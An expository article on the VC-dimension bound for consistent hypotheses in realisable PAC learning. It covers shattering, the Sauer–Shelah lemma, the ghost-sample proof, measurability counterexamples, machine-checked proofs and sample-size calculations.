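# The VC-dimension bound on the error of hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly (realisable PAC learning)

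## What does the bound say, and in what setting?

The VC-dimension bound for the realisable case is an upper limit on how often a rule errs on new cases if it made no mistakes on the examples used to choose it. The bound belongs to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of rules inferred from examples. It depends on the number of examples, m, and the VC dimension, d, a whole number that measures how varied the learner's possible rules are. Up to a constant factor, the limit is d log(m/d)/m. If d stays fixed, ten times as many examples reduce the limit by a factor somewhat less than ten. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who laid the foundations of statistical learning theory in Moscow in the 1960s.

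A rule can fit every past example and still be wrong about nearly every new case, for instance if it memorises the examples and answers "no" to everything else. The bound shows that a perfect record does carry information about new cases when the learner chooses from a set of rules with finite VC dimension.

### Examples, hypotheses and error

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), illustrate the setting with the example of "medium build". Suppose a man has medium build if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall. The learner does not know these four numbers. It receives the weights and heights of some randomly chosen men, each correctly labelled as having medium build or not, and must produce a rule for judging men it has not seen. It knows in advance only that the true rule is a rectangle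 in the weight–height plane, with sides parallel to the axes.

In general, the domain is the set of all points that a rule may have to label (in the example, weight–height pairs). Points are drawn from an unknown probability distribution P over the domain. The target is the rule that produces the true labels, yes or no. A sample of size m consists of m points drawn independently from P, each with the target's label. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules, called hypotheses, that the learner may consider (in the example, all axis-parallel rectangles).

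The error of a hypothesis h, written er(h), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh point drawn from P. The learner can't observe er(h) directly, because P and the target are both unknown, but it can check whether h labels every example in the sample correctly. A hypothesis that does so is consistent, and the set of all consistent hypotheses is the version space. For the rectangles, the version space usually has infinitely many members. It includes the smallest rectangle around all the men of medium build in the sample, and any slightly larger one that still excludes every man labelled "no".

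In the realisable case, some hypothesis in H has error zero, so the version space is non-empty with probability 1. In the agnostic case, H may contain no such hypothesis, and we compare the learner's error with that of the best hypothesis in H.

No learner can guarantee a low error, since an unlucky sample might consist of the same example drawn repeatedly. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, therefore set a standard with two tolerances, now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. For every distribution P and every target in H, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule with error at most ε. Here ε is the accuracy and δ is the confidence parameter. The smallest sample size m at which a learner meets this standard is the learner's sample complexity. The sample complexity of H is the smallest that any learner attains.

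Valiant's own version used a single parameter for both tolerances. Valiant chose this for simplicity and remarked that two would be more precise. The learner saw only positive examples, but it could also ask a routine, called an oracle, whether any case it chose fell under the concept. It also had to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time could grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The VC bound concerns only the number of examples, and finding a consistent hypothesis can still be very hard computationally.

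### Shattering and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many rectangles, so an argument that counts individual hypotheses does not work. But two rectangles that contain the same points of a finite set label that set identically, so we can count the different labellings that H produces instead of the hypotheses themselves. The growth function of H gives the largest number of labellings that H produces on any set of m points. It is at most 2^m, the number of all possible labellings.

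H shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, and it is infinite if H shatters arbitrarily large finite sets. To prove that the dimension is d, one must show that H shatters some set of d points but no set of d + 1 points. Most of the standard examples below come from Blumer and colleagues.

Intervals on the line, with the points inside labelled "yes" and those outside labelled "no", have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. Given three, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. For m points, the growth function is m(m + 1)/2 + 1, since an interval contains either a run of neighbouring points or none. This gives all 4 labellings at m = 2 and 7 of the 8 at m = 3.

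Unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s. Any labelling of 2s points has at most s runs of "yes", and one interval can cover each run. An alternating labelling of 2s + 1 points that begins with "yes" has s + 1 runs, so s intervals cannot produce it. If the number of intervals has no limit, the VC dimension is infinite.

Axis-parallel rectangles in n dimensions have VC dimension 2n, so the class in the medium-build example has VC dimension 4. The centres of the 2n faces of an axis-parallel cube can be shattered, because pulling one face slightly inward excludes that face's point and no other. No set of 2n + 1 points can be shattered. The smallest rectangle containing the set has at least one of the points on each of its 2n faces. If we choose one point from each face, at least one point in the set is left over. Every rectangle that contains the chosen points also contains the leftover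 point, so no rectangle can label the chosen points "yes" and the leftover point "no".

Half-spaces in n dimensions, the rules that answer "yes" on one side of a flat boundary, have VC dimension n + 1. They shatter the set made up of the origin and the n unit vectors along the axes. For any labelling of these points, the sign of a linear function gives the right labels if each coordinate has weight +1 or −1, matching the label of its unit vector, and the constant term is +1/2 or −1/2, matching the label of the origin. Half-spaces cannot shatter any set of n + 2 points because, by Radon's theorem, the points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary can separate two such groups.

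A finite class has VC dimension at most log₂ of its size, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d different rules. The VC dimension can be far smaller than this limit. Blumer and colleagues consider half-spaces restricted to strings of n zeros and ones. There are between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 2^(n²) distinct rules in this class, so for n = 100 the log₂ of its size is between 4,950 and 10,000, while its VC dimension is at most 101.

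In several of these examples, d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. For example, the class of rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(θx) has one parameter, θ, but infinite VC dimension.

When the VC dimension d is finite, the growth function grows only polynomially in m. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971) that the growth function either equals 2^m for every m or is bounded by m^k + 1 for some fixed k. The error bound needs a sharper form of this result, in which the growth function is at most (em/d)^d once m is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. For rectangles in the plane and 100 points, this allows at most about 21 million labellings, out of roughly 10^30 conceivable ones.

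### The bound and its terms

Let H have VC dimension d ≥ 1, let P be any distribution on the domain, let the target be any member of H, and let m be at least d. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every consistent hypothesis h satisfies

er(h) ≤ (2/m) · ( d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ) ).

Hanneke (2015) gives this form in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, with constants that go back to Blumer and colleagues.

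The factor 2/m sets the overall rate. The first term inside the bracket accounts for the learner's freedom to choose among hypotheses. It is the logarithm of (2em/d)^d, an upper limit on the number of labellings H can produce on 2m points. The limit is for 2m points because the proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Doubling m halves the factor in front and adds exactly d inside the bracket, so the guaranteed error falls by a little less than half.

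The second term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Halving δ adds exactly 1 to the bracket, so requiring high confidence raises the bound only slightly. This term does not depend on d, so the confidence requirement adds to the effect of the class's richness rather than multiplying it.

For the medium-build problem with 10,000 men and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 54.9 and the second about 5.3, so the bound is 1.2 per cent. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises it to 1.4 per cent. With few examples, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the bound excludes no error rate. If we ignore the confidence term, the right-hand side drops below 1 only when m exceeds about 12d.

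### One draw serves every hypothesis

In the statement of the bound, "every consistent hypothesis" comes after "with probability at least 1 − δ", so the guarantee holds for all consistent hypotheses at once. This accounts for most of the bound's strength and most of the difficulty of proving it.

The bound is simpler for a single hypothesis fixed before anyone sees the data, because it involves neither d nor a logarithm of m. If the hypothesis has error greater than ε, it is correct on a random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It is correct on all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/m. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis either makes a mistake on the sample or has error at most ln(1/δ)/m. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.03 per cent, about forty times smaller than the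 figure for rectangles.

A learner cannot use this calculation, because it chooses its hypothesis after seeing the sample, and every sample can fit some bad hypothesis even when each particular bad hypothesis is extremely unlikely to fit. Let H be the class of all finite unions of intervals, let P be uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the target label all of them "yes". For any sample, the learner can put a tiny interval around each example and answer "no" everywhere else. This hypothesis is consistent with the sample, but its error is nearly 1. If the learner had fixed the same hypothesis before the draw, the first example would almost certainly have fallen outside its intervals.

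If H is finite, adding up the hypotheses' probabilities of failure repairs the argument. Blumer and colleagues multiply e^(−εm) by the number of hypotheses, |H|, and obtain the limit ln(|H|/δ)/m on the error of all consistent hypotheses at once. For small classes this is simpler than the VC bound and often slightly tighter. For half-spaces on strings of n zeros and ones it is much looser when n is large, since the logarithm of |H| grows like n² and the VC dimension only like n. It gives no limit for rectangles, because that class is infinite. The VC bound covers both cases by replacing the number of hypotheses with the number of ways H can label 2m points.

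For a single sample, the bound applies to every hypothesis in the version space at once, including the worst. The learner may therefore pick one for any reason, whether because it is simple, because the search reached it first, or because an adversary recommended it. Blumer and colleagues apply this to half-spaces. The perceptron algorithm, which cycles through the examples and corrects a linear boundary until it separates them, has the same bound as linear programming or any other method that ends with a separating half-space, however the method searches. Because the bound is this general, it is no tighter when the learner chooses well within the version space. For some classes and some learners, a finer analysis removes the logarithm.

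### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound is only an upper limit on the error of consistent hypotheses, so a consistent hypothesis may have a much lower error than the formula gives. The bound does not apply to a hypothesis that makes even one mistake on the sample. The theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 limits how far the observed frequency can be above or below the true probability, for all members of a class, but this limit shrinks more slowly as the sample size m grows.

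The bound holds for every distribution P, and the learner need not know or estimate P. The examples must be drawn independently, and the new cases must come from the same P, so a learner trained on army recruits has no guarantee about schoolboys. Because the same formula covers the least favourable P, it can greatly overestimate the error under an ordinary one.

In the version of the bound that Blumer and colleagues prove, the target can be any measurable set, whether or not it belongs to H, and the inequality applies to every hypothesis in H that is consistent with the sample. Realisability, the assumption that the target belongs to H, ensures that at least one such hypothesis exists. Without it, there may be no hypothesis in H that fits the sample, in which case the bound holds vacuously.

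The theorem also requires the events in its proof to have well-defined probabilities, and for pathological classes they do not. Blumer and colleagues give an example with VC dimension 1 for which the theorem is false. Assuming the continuum hypothesis (a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms leave undecided), one can arrange the numbers from 0 to 1 in a transfinite order such that only countably many come before any given one. Let H consist of all the "tails" of this order, including the empty one, let P be uniform, and let the target label everything "no". The tail that begins after the last sampled point contains none of the sample, so it is consistent. It leaves out only countably many numbers, which have total probability zero, so its error is 1, however large the sample. This cannot happen for classes such as rectangles and half-spaces, because countably many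 of their members suffice to approximate all the rest, point by point.

### Where the bound comes from

The earliest work on the bound was in statistics. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted the results of their 1971 paper by July 1966, and they announced them in 1968 in a three-page note in the proceedings of the USSR Academy of Sciences. Bottou (2013) observes in *In hindsight* that the note already gave the construction of learning algorithms as a reason for wanting such theorems, although it did not yet spell out the quantity now called the VC dimension. The 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition* developed the application to learning. In Bottou's account, this later work separated three questions that earlier arguments had not distinguished: how well the class can approximate the truth, how well a sample identifies a good member of the class, and how hard the computation is. The VC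 bound concerns the second question.

A version of the bound for rules that make no mistakes on the sample predates Valiant's work. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, trace one to a 1976 technical report by Devroye and Wagner. In the notation used here, it bounds the probability that a consistent hypothesis has error at least ε by 4(2em/d)^d e^(−εm/4).

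Valiant approached the subject through the theory of computation. He was thinking of Boolean formulas and did not use the VC dimension. Geometers worked with the same mathematics in another form. In 1987 David Haussler and Emo Welzl introduced the ε-net while designing data structures for searching sets of points. Given a family of regions, an ε-net is a small set of points that includes at least one from every region holding at least a fraction ε of the whole. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Size of Epsilon-Nets*, by Pach and Tardos, states the central theorem that a family of bounded VC dimension always has an ε-net of size on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε). A random sample of about that size is usually an ε-net.

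A hypothesis's error is the probability of the region of the domain where it disagrees with the target. The hypothesis is consistent with the sample exactly when no sampled point falls in that region. So if the sample contains a point from every such region of probability greater than ε, no hypothesis with error above ε can be consistent.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Manfred Warmuth, in a 1986 conference paper and the full 1989 article, extended Valiant's criterion from Boolean formulas to regions of Euclidean space and simplified Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument, following Haussler and Welzl. They proved that some learner meets the criterion with a sample size that depends only on ε and δ if and only if the VC dimension is finite. They also improved the constants. Their theorem states that the probability that some consistent hypothesis has error above ε is at most 2(2em/d)^d 2^(−εm/2).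 Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the form of the bound above.

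## How is the bound proved?

The bound has to hold for every consistent hypothesis at once, so the proof adds up probabilities of failure. For a finite class, the sum has one term for each hypothesis. This doesn't work for an infinite class, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the sample with an imaginary second sample, which gives a finite sum instead. The version below comes from the appendix of the paper by Blumer and colleagues.

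### Finite classes

Let H be finite, and call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. The set of bad hypotheses depends on P and the target but not on the sample, so it is fixed before the sample is drawn, although the learner is not given this set.

As shown earlier, any one bad hypothesis survives all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

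m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With this many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis with error greater than ε makes at least one mistake on the sample. When this happens, any hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly has error at most ε.

We cannot skip the sum and apply the calculation for a single hypothesis to the learner's output h, because h depends on the sample. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, write out the wrong proof that does this and identify its error. Once we condition on h being bad, the examples are no longer independent draws from P. The conditional probability that h fits the sample is 1, because the learner only outputs hypotheses that fit.

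The finite-class bound weakens as the class grows. If the sides of the rectangle in the medium-build problem may lie only at whole pounds from 100 to 299 and whole inches from 48 to 83, there are about 13.4 million rectangles, and the formula requires 1,941 examples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If the sides may lie at tenths of a pound and tenths of an inch, there are about ten thousand times as many rectangles, and the formula requires 2,859 examples. Each further decimal place adds about 920. With real-valued sides the formula gives no finite answer, even though the learning problem has hardly changed.

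### Why counting the labellings of the sample is not enough

Most of those extra rectangles are indistinguishable on any given sample. Schapire and Mittal's simplest illustration is the class of half-lines, which label every number beyond some threshold "yes". There are infinitely many thresholds, but they produce only five labellings on four points, and m + 1 on m points. If the growth function of H, written Π(m), could simply replace |H|, the probability that a bad hypothesis survives would be at most Π(m)(1 − ε)^m.

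This step is invalid because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of hypotheses on a list fixed before the draw, whereas the labellings of a sample depend on the draw. Once the sample is drawn, all consistent hypotheses give it the same, correct labelling. These hypotheses include the target, hypotheses very close to it, and hypotheses that are wrong almost everywhere else, so counting labellings gives no information about their errors outside the sample.

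The resulting inequality can also be badly false. One counterexample uses the class of unions of up to ten intervals, a uniform distribution P on the numbers from 0 to 1, a target that answers "yes" everywhere, and a sample of ten examples. The class produces all 1,024 labellings of ten points, so for ε = 0.9 the shortcut would bound the probability of a bad consistent hypothesis by 1,024 × 0.1^10, or about one in ten million. The true probability is 1, because ten tiny intervals, one around each example, always form such a hypothesis.

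The shortcut appears even in careful work. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* (Gupta, 2026), a guide to a computer-checked development of learning theory, uses it to derive the realisable-case rate informally. The derivation gives the right order of magnitude but is not a proof.

A correct proof must count the labellings that the hypotheses produce on a set of points, and those points must also be enough to detect a hypothesis with large error. A second sample will provide such a set. The count is useful only if it grows slowly with the number of points, so the lemma that bounds its growth comes first.

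### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Let C(m, i) be the number of ways to choose i points out of m. The lemma states that if H has VC dimension d, then

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

Let Φ(d, m) denote the sum on the right. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published the lemma independently in 1972, slightly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

To prove it, we describe each labelling of any set S of m points by the subset that it labels "yes". The labellings that H produces then form a family F of subsets of S, and F shatters no set of more than d points. We show by induction on m that any such family has at most Φ(d, m) members.

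In the starting case m = 0, the only subset is the empty one. In the other starting case, d = 0, F has at most one member. If it had two, some point would be in one but not the other, and F would shatter that point.

For the induction step, choose a point x in S and delete it from every member of F. This gives a family F₁ of subsets of the remaining m − 1 points. Deleting x can make two members of F coincide, but only if they differed at x and nowhere else. Let F₂ be the family of subsets A of the remaining points for which both A and A with x added belong to F. Each member of F₂ accounts for exactly one lost set, so

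|F| = |F₁| + |F₂|.

F shatters every set that F₁ shatters, so the VC dimension of F₁ is at most d. The VC dimension of F₂ is at most d − 1. To see why, suppose F₂ shatters a set A. Then every labelling of A occurs in F both with x and without x, so F shatters A together with x. That set has at most d points, so A has at most d − 1.

The induction hypothesis implies that |F| is at most Φ(d, m − 1) + Φ(d − 1, m − 1). This sum equals Φ(d, m) by Pascal's rule, C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1) = C(m, i), which completes the proof.

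Intervals on three points illustrate the lemma. An interval can pick out every subset of {1, 2, 3} except {1, 3}, so F has 7 members. When the point 2 is deleted, F₁ consists of all 4 subsets of {1, 3}, and F₂ consists of the empty set, {1} and {3}. F₂ excludes {1, 3} because {1, 3} is missing from F. The sizes of F₁ and F₂ add up to the size of F, since 4 + 3 = 7. Here F has VC dimension d = 2, F₂ has VC dimension 1, and Φ(2, 3) = 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so the lemma holds with equality. No smaller bound can hold for all classes, since the class of all sets of at most d points produces exactly Φ(d, m) labellings on any m points.

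A short calculation turns the sum into the simpler form (em/d)^d. Suppose m ≥ d. For every i up to d, the number (d/m)^i is at least (d/m)^d. Hence

(d/m)^d · Φ(d, m) ≤ Σ C(m, i)(d/m)^i ≤ (1 + d/m)^m ≤ e^d.

The middle sum runs over i from 0 to d. The second inequality follows from adding the terms from i = d + 1 to m and applying the binomial theorem. Dividing by (d/m)^d gives Φ(d, m) ≤ (em/d)^d.

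Blumer and colleagues instead use the sharper intermediate bound 2m^d/d!. For rectangles in the plane and 100 points, the sum Φ is about 4.1 million, the intermediate bound is 8.3 million, and (em/d)^d is 21 million. These differences hardly affect the error bound, because it contains only the logarithm of the count.

### Drawing a second sample

The rest of the proof is easier to write in terms of error regions than hypotheses. The error region of h is the set of points where h and the target disagree. It has probability er(h), and h is consistent with the sample exactly when no sampled point lies in it.

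Because we compare both hypotheses with the same target, two hypotheses label a finite set of points identically exactly when their error regions contain the same points of that set. So the error regions pick out as many subsets of any finite set as H produces labellings of it, and they have the same growth function Π as H, whatever the target is.

Let A be the event that some error region of probability above ε contains none of the m sampled points. The proof shows that A is unlikely by using a hypothetical second sample of m points, called a ghost sample, drawn from the same P independently of the first. Let B be the event that some error region of probability above ε contains none of the first m points and at least εm/2 of the second m.

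If m ≥ 2/ε, the probability of A is at most twice the probability of B. To see why, fix a first sample for which A occurs, and choose an error region that the sample misses and whose probability p is greater than ε. This choice depends only on the first sample, so the points in the second sample are still independent draws, and the number that land in the region follows a binomial distribution with mean pm. This number should be well above εm/2, which is less than half the mean.

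Chebyshev's inequality makes this precise for large m. The variance is at most pm, so the number of hits falls below half its mean with probability at most pm/(pm/2)² = 4/(pm), which is less than 1/2 once m ≥ 8/ε. For m between 2/ε and 8/ε, Blumer and colleagues check the exact binomial probabilities case by case. The tightest case is just above m = 2/ε, where at least two hits are required and the mean can be barely more than two. When ε is small, the probability of at least two hits in this case is about 59 per cent.

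So whenever A occurs in the first sample, B occurs with probability greater than 1/2 over the draw of the second sample. Averaging over all first samples gives Pr(B) ≥ ½ Pr(A).

Event A concerns regions that miss the sample but have substantial probability, which the sample alone doesn't determine. Event B replaces that probability with a count of hits in the second sample. B therefore depends only on which of the 2m points each region contains, and the growth function limits the number of possibilities.

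### Shuffling the two samples

All 2m points are independent draws from the same distribution, so every order of them is equally likely. We can therefore draw all 2m points first, then shuffle them and call the first m the sample. Once the 2m points are fixed, the error regions pick out at most Π(2m) different subsets of them, which we call patterns. The patterns are fixed before the shuffle, and the shuffle is the only remaining source of chance, so a union bound over patterns is valid, unlike the union bound over labellings of the sample.

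A pattern has l hits if l of the 2m points lie in the region, counting a repeated point each time it occurs. Such a pattern can produce event B only if l is at least εm/2 and the shuffle puts all l hits in the second half.

If m = 4 and l = 2, the 2 hits are equally likely to occupy any of the 28 pairs of the 8 places. Six of these pairs lie entirely in the second half, so the probability that both hits land there is 6/28, or about 0.21, which is below 1/4. Placing the hits one at a time gives the same probability. The first hit lands in the second half with probability 4/8. If it does, three of the remaining seven places are in that half, so the second hit lands there with probability 3/7.

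In general, the probability that all l hits land in the second half is

[m(m − 1)…(m − l + 1)] / [2m(2m − 1)…(2m − l + 1)].

Each factor on top is at most half the factor below it, so the fraction is at most 2^(−l). (If l is greater than m, the probability is zero.) Since l is at least εm/2, a single pattern produces B with probability at most 2^(−εm/2).

A simpler shuffle would also work. It pairs the i-th point of the first sample with the i-th point of the second and swaps the members of each pair independently with probability 1/2. If some pair consists of two hits, one of them always ends up in the first half, so B cannot occur through this pattern. Otherwise the l hits lie in l different pairs, and all of them end up in the second half with probability exactly 2^(−l).

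### Adding up the patterns

There are at most Π(2m) patterns, so B has probability at most Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2). This is true for every possible collection of 2m points, and therefore also on average over collections. Combining it with the previous comparison of A and B gives

Pr(A) ≤ 2 · Π(2m) · 2^(−εm/2).

The comparison required m ≥ 2/ε, but for smaller m the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality is trivially true. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(2m) is at most (2em/d)^d. Substitute this, set the right-hand side equal to δ, and take logarithms to base 2:

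1 + d log₂(2em/d) − εm/2 = log₂ δ.

Solving for ε gives ε = (2/m)(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)), the bound stated earlier. Fixing ε and solving for m instead gives a sufficient sample size.

In the medium-build problem with 10,000 men and δ = 0.05, the bound gives ε = 1.2 per cent. An error region of that probability gets about 120 hits in the second sample on average, and the proof requires at least 61. For any one pattern with that many hits, the chance that a shuffle puts them all in the second half is less than one in 10^18. There may be as many as 3.4 × 10^16 patterns, so these chances add up to at most about 0.025, and the factor 2 from the ghost sample raises this to 0.05.

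Two parts of the argument are looser than necessary. One is the bound for each pattern. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the probability of survival was at most e^(−εm), which is roughly 2^(−1.44εm). The two-sample argument gives 2^(−εm/2) for each pattern, an exponent nearly three times smaller. This loss affects only the constant factor in the bound.

The union bound can loosen the result much more, because it adds the patterns' failure probabilities as if no two patterns could fail together. Half-lines are an extreme case. They produce 2m + 1 labellings on 2m points, so with m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 the proof limits the probability of A to 2 × 2,001 × 2^(−25), about one in 8,400. But the error region of a half-line is the stretch between its threshold and the target's. If P is continuous, the error regions of all bad half-lines on one side of the target contain the same stretch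 of probability ε next to the target's threshold. A bad half-line can therefore fit the sample only if the sample misses one of these two stretches, which has probability at most 2 × 0.95^1000, or about one in 10^22. The logarithm of m in the bound comes entirely from the number of patterns, which is almost irrelevant for half-lines because the patterns overlap so heavily.

### When the probabilities do not exist

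The argument assigns probabilities to A and B, so both must be measurable. Each is a union over all bad hypotheses, and if H is uncountable, such a union can fail to be measurable even when every hypothesis is an ordinary set. Blumer and colleagues therefore require H to be "well behaved", a condition they credit to Shai Ben-David. It means that A and B are measurable for every m, every ε, every distribution P and every target that is a Borel set. A Borel set is one that can be built from intervals (or boxes, in higher dimensions) by repeated countable unions and complements.

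A simple test covers most classes in practice. H is well behaved if it has a countable subset such that every hypothesis in H is the pointwise limit of a sequence from that subset. For closed rectangles, the ones with rational sides form such a subset. A class can fail this test and still be well behaved. One example is the class of all single points between 0 and 1, which fails because a sequence of single points converges pointwise to {x} only if it eventually equals {x}.

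The counterexample described earlier, in which a consistent learner always has error 1, shows exactly where the proof fails. Its hypotheses are the tails of a transfinite ordering of the numbers in which only countably many come before any given one, and the correct label is "no" for every number. Of any two tails, one contains the other, so the class can't shatter two points.

Let m = 1, and call the sampled point x and the ghost point y. Since the target answers "no" everywhere, each tail is its own error region, and every non-empty tail has probability 1. Event B then occurs exactly when y comes after x in the order, because some tail must contain y and exclude x. If we fix x, all but countably many numbers come after it, so B has probability 1. If we fix y, only countably many numbers come before it, so B has probability 0. Shuffling suggests 1/2, since x and y are equally likely to appear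 in either order. A measurable event has only one probability, so B is not measurable. The comparison of A and B relies on fixing x, which gives 1, and the shuffling step relies on the value 1/2, so the two steps contradict each other here. *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015) also traces the failure to the double-sample argument and finds it already at m = 1.

This order exists only under the continuum hypothesis, which left some doubt about whether the problem was real or an artefact of an optional axiom. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, attributes the original construction to Durst and Dudley and calls the continuum hypothesis arguably unnatural in probability theory. Pestov also proved that under Martin's Axiom, a much milder assumption, every class of finite VC dimension is PAC learnable, with no further condition on the class. This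 does not contradict the counterexample, because PAC learnability requires only that some learner succeeds, whereas the VC bound applies to every consistent learner.

Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, settled the matter by constructing a counterexample from the standard axioms of set theory alone. They replace the tails with a growing chain of Borel sets that are each null (of probability zero) but whose union Y is not. To build the chain, they take a collection of null sets whose union is not null, with as few members as possible, and add the members one by one. At each stage they have used fewer sets than the minimum, so the union so far is still null and lies inside a null Borel set. Finally, they adjust P so that every measurable set containing Y has probability 1.

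The class consists of the chain together with the empty set and the whole interval from 0 to 1. Again, one of any two hypotheses contains the other, so the VC dimension is 1. Let the target be the whole interval. If all the sampled points lie in Y, the learner outputs the first set in the chain that contains them all. This hypothesis is consistent with the sample, but its error is 1. Such samples have outer probability 1 at every sample size, meaning that no measurable event of smaller probability contains them all. This is slightly weaker than saying that the learner always fails, because a sample may include a point outside Y, and then the learner outputs the target. Campos and colleagues do not rule out that a different learner succeeds on the same class.

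So finite VC dimension alone does not imply the bound, and the theorem also needs a regularity condition, though it can be mild. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, studies the event that some hypothesis has an error rate at least ε/2 higher on the ghost sample than on the real one, which includes the event B. It is enough for this event to be measurable up to a set of probability zero, and Gupta proves that it is whenever one can describe the hypotheses by a parameter θ in a Borel way. For rectangles, θ is the list of the four sides.

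The proof considers all triples of a parameter θ, a sample and a ghost sample for which the hypothesis with parameter θ does this much worse on the ghost sample. These triples form a Borel set, and dropping θ from each one gives the bad event. Such a projection need not be a Borel set, but by a classical theorem it is measurable up to a null set for every P. The same reasoning applies to A and B, because their extra requirement that the error region have probability above ε is also a Borel condition on θ. Practically every class used in machine learning has such a description, so the pathologies don't affect ordinary applications of the bound.

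Gupta also shows that the proof does not need the bad event to be Borel. In the example, H consists of the empty set and the one-point subsets of a set of real numbers that is the projection of a Borel set but is not itself Borel. With one example and one ghost example, the bad event is not Borel, but the proof still works because the event is measurable up to a null set.

### Machine-checked proofs

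Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Gupta's Lean project covers a large part of the theory around the bound. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* describes the project as 354 theorems in more than 21,000 lines, with no gaps. The central theorem states, among other things, that under a measurability condition a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The project also contains a proof of the Sauer–Shelah lemma in the form of the sum of binomial coefficients, and a separate file, *Symmetrization and Ghost Sample Infrastructure*, contains the ghost-sample and permutation argument.

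The checked theorem is weaker than the VC bound because it establishes only that a sufficient sample size exists, not that it is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. *PAC Learning Theorems*, the documentation of the Lean file, defines learnability with a sample size that is an unspecified function of ε and δ. The proof is also different, because it uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that observed and true error rates are close for all hypotheses, which yields a sample size that grows as 1/ε². In the written guide, a tag links each checked statement to its Lean proof, but the theorem that gives the faster realisable rate has no tag. That theorem's informal proof is the one that counts labellings of the sample itself.

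Another Lean library, *FormalSLT*, lists both the Sauer–Shelah lemma for finite set families and VC bounds on the gap between observed and true error, but no separate bound for consistent hypotheses.

The earlier paper *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) proves a realisable-case guarantee only for rules that compare a number with a threshold, and it names general VC theory as a next step. The most technical part was proving that an interval with the appropriate probability exists. According to the paper, standard textbook proofs either omit this step or get it wrong. The step is difficult because P may put positive probability on a single point, and then there may be no interval next to the threshold with probability exactly ε.

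## How many examples does the bound ask for, and how many are unavoidable?

The bound limits the error for a given sample size, but someone deciding how much data to collect needs to know what sample size is guaranteed to keep the error below a chosen level. The running example here is a class of VC dimension d = 10 with a confidence parameter δ = 0.01. The bound is about 0.20 with 1,000 examples, 0.026 with 10,000 and 0.0033 with 100,000. Because of the logarithm in the bound, the first tenfold increase in the sample divides it by only 7.5, and the next by 8.0.

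### From an error bound to a sample size

The bound is at most ε when

εm/2 ≥ d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ).

The sample size m appears on both sides, so we can't simply rearrange the inequality, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. We guess a value of m, work out the right-hand side, multiply by 2/ε and use the result as the next guess. For ε = 0.01, a first guess of 10,000 leads to 26,346, then 29,141, then 29,432, and the sequence settles at about 29,500.

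To see how the answer depends on ε, write m as x · d/ε and ignore the confidence term for the moment. The condition becomes

x/2 ≥ log₂(1/ε) + log₂(2ex).

The last term grows much more slowly than x, so for small ε the smallest solution x is roughly 2 log₂(1/ε). At this sample size m/d equals x/ε, so log(m/d) is log(1/ε) + log x. This is why the error bound contains log(m/d) and the sample size contains log(1/ε). The log x term is still significant at moderate accuracies. In the running example log₂(m/d) is about 11.5, of which log₂(1/ε) contributes 6.6 and log₂ x contributes 4.9.

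Blumer and colleagues give a closed form. Every consistent hypothesis has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ).

They derive it by giving each term on the right of the original inequality half of the left-hand side. The confidence term needs εm/4 ≥ log₂(2/δ), which is the first part of the maximum. The other term needs εm/4 ≥ d log₂(2em/d). Substituting m = (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) and simplifying turns this into

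169/(16eε) ≥ log₂(13/ε).

At ε = 1, the left side is about 3.89 and the right side is about 3.70. As ε shrinks, the left side grows faster, so the inequality holds for every ε below 1. With 12 in place of 13, the inequality would fail at ε = 1.

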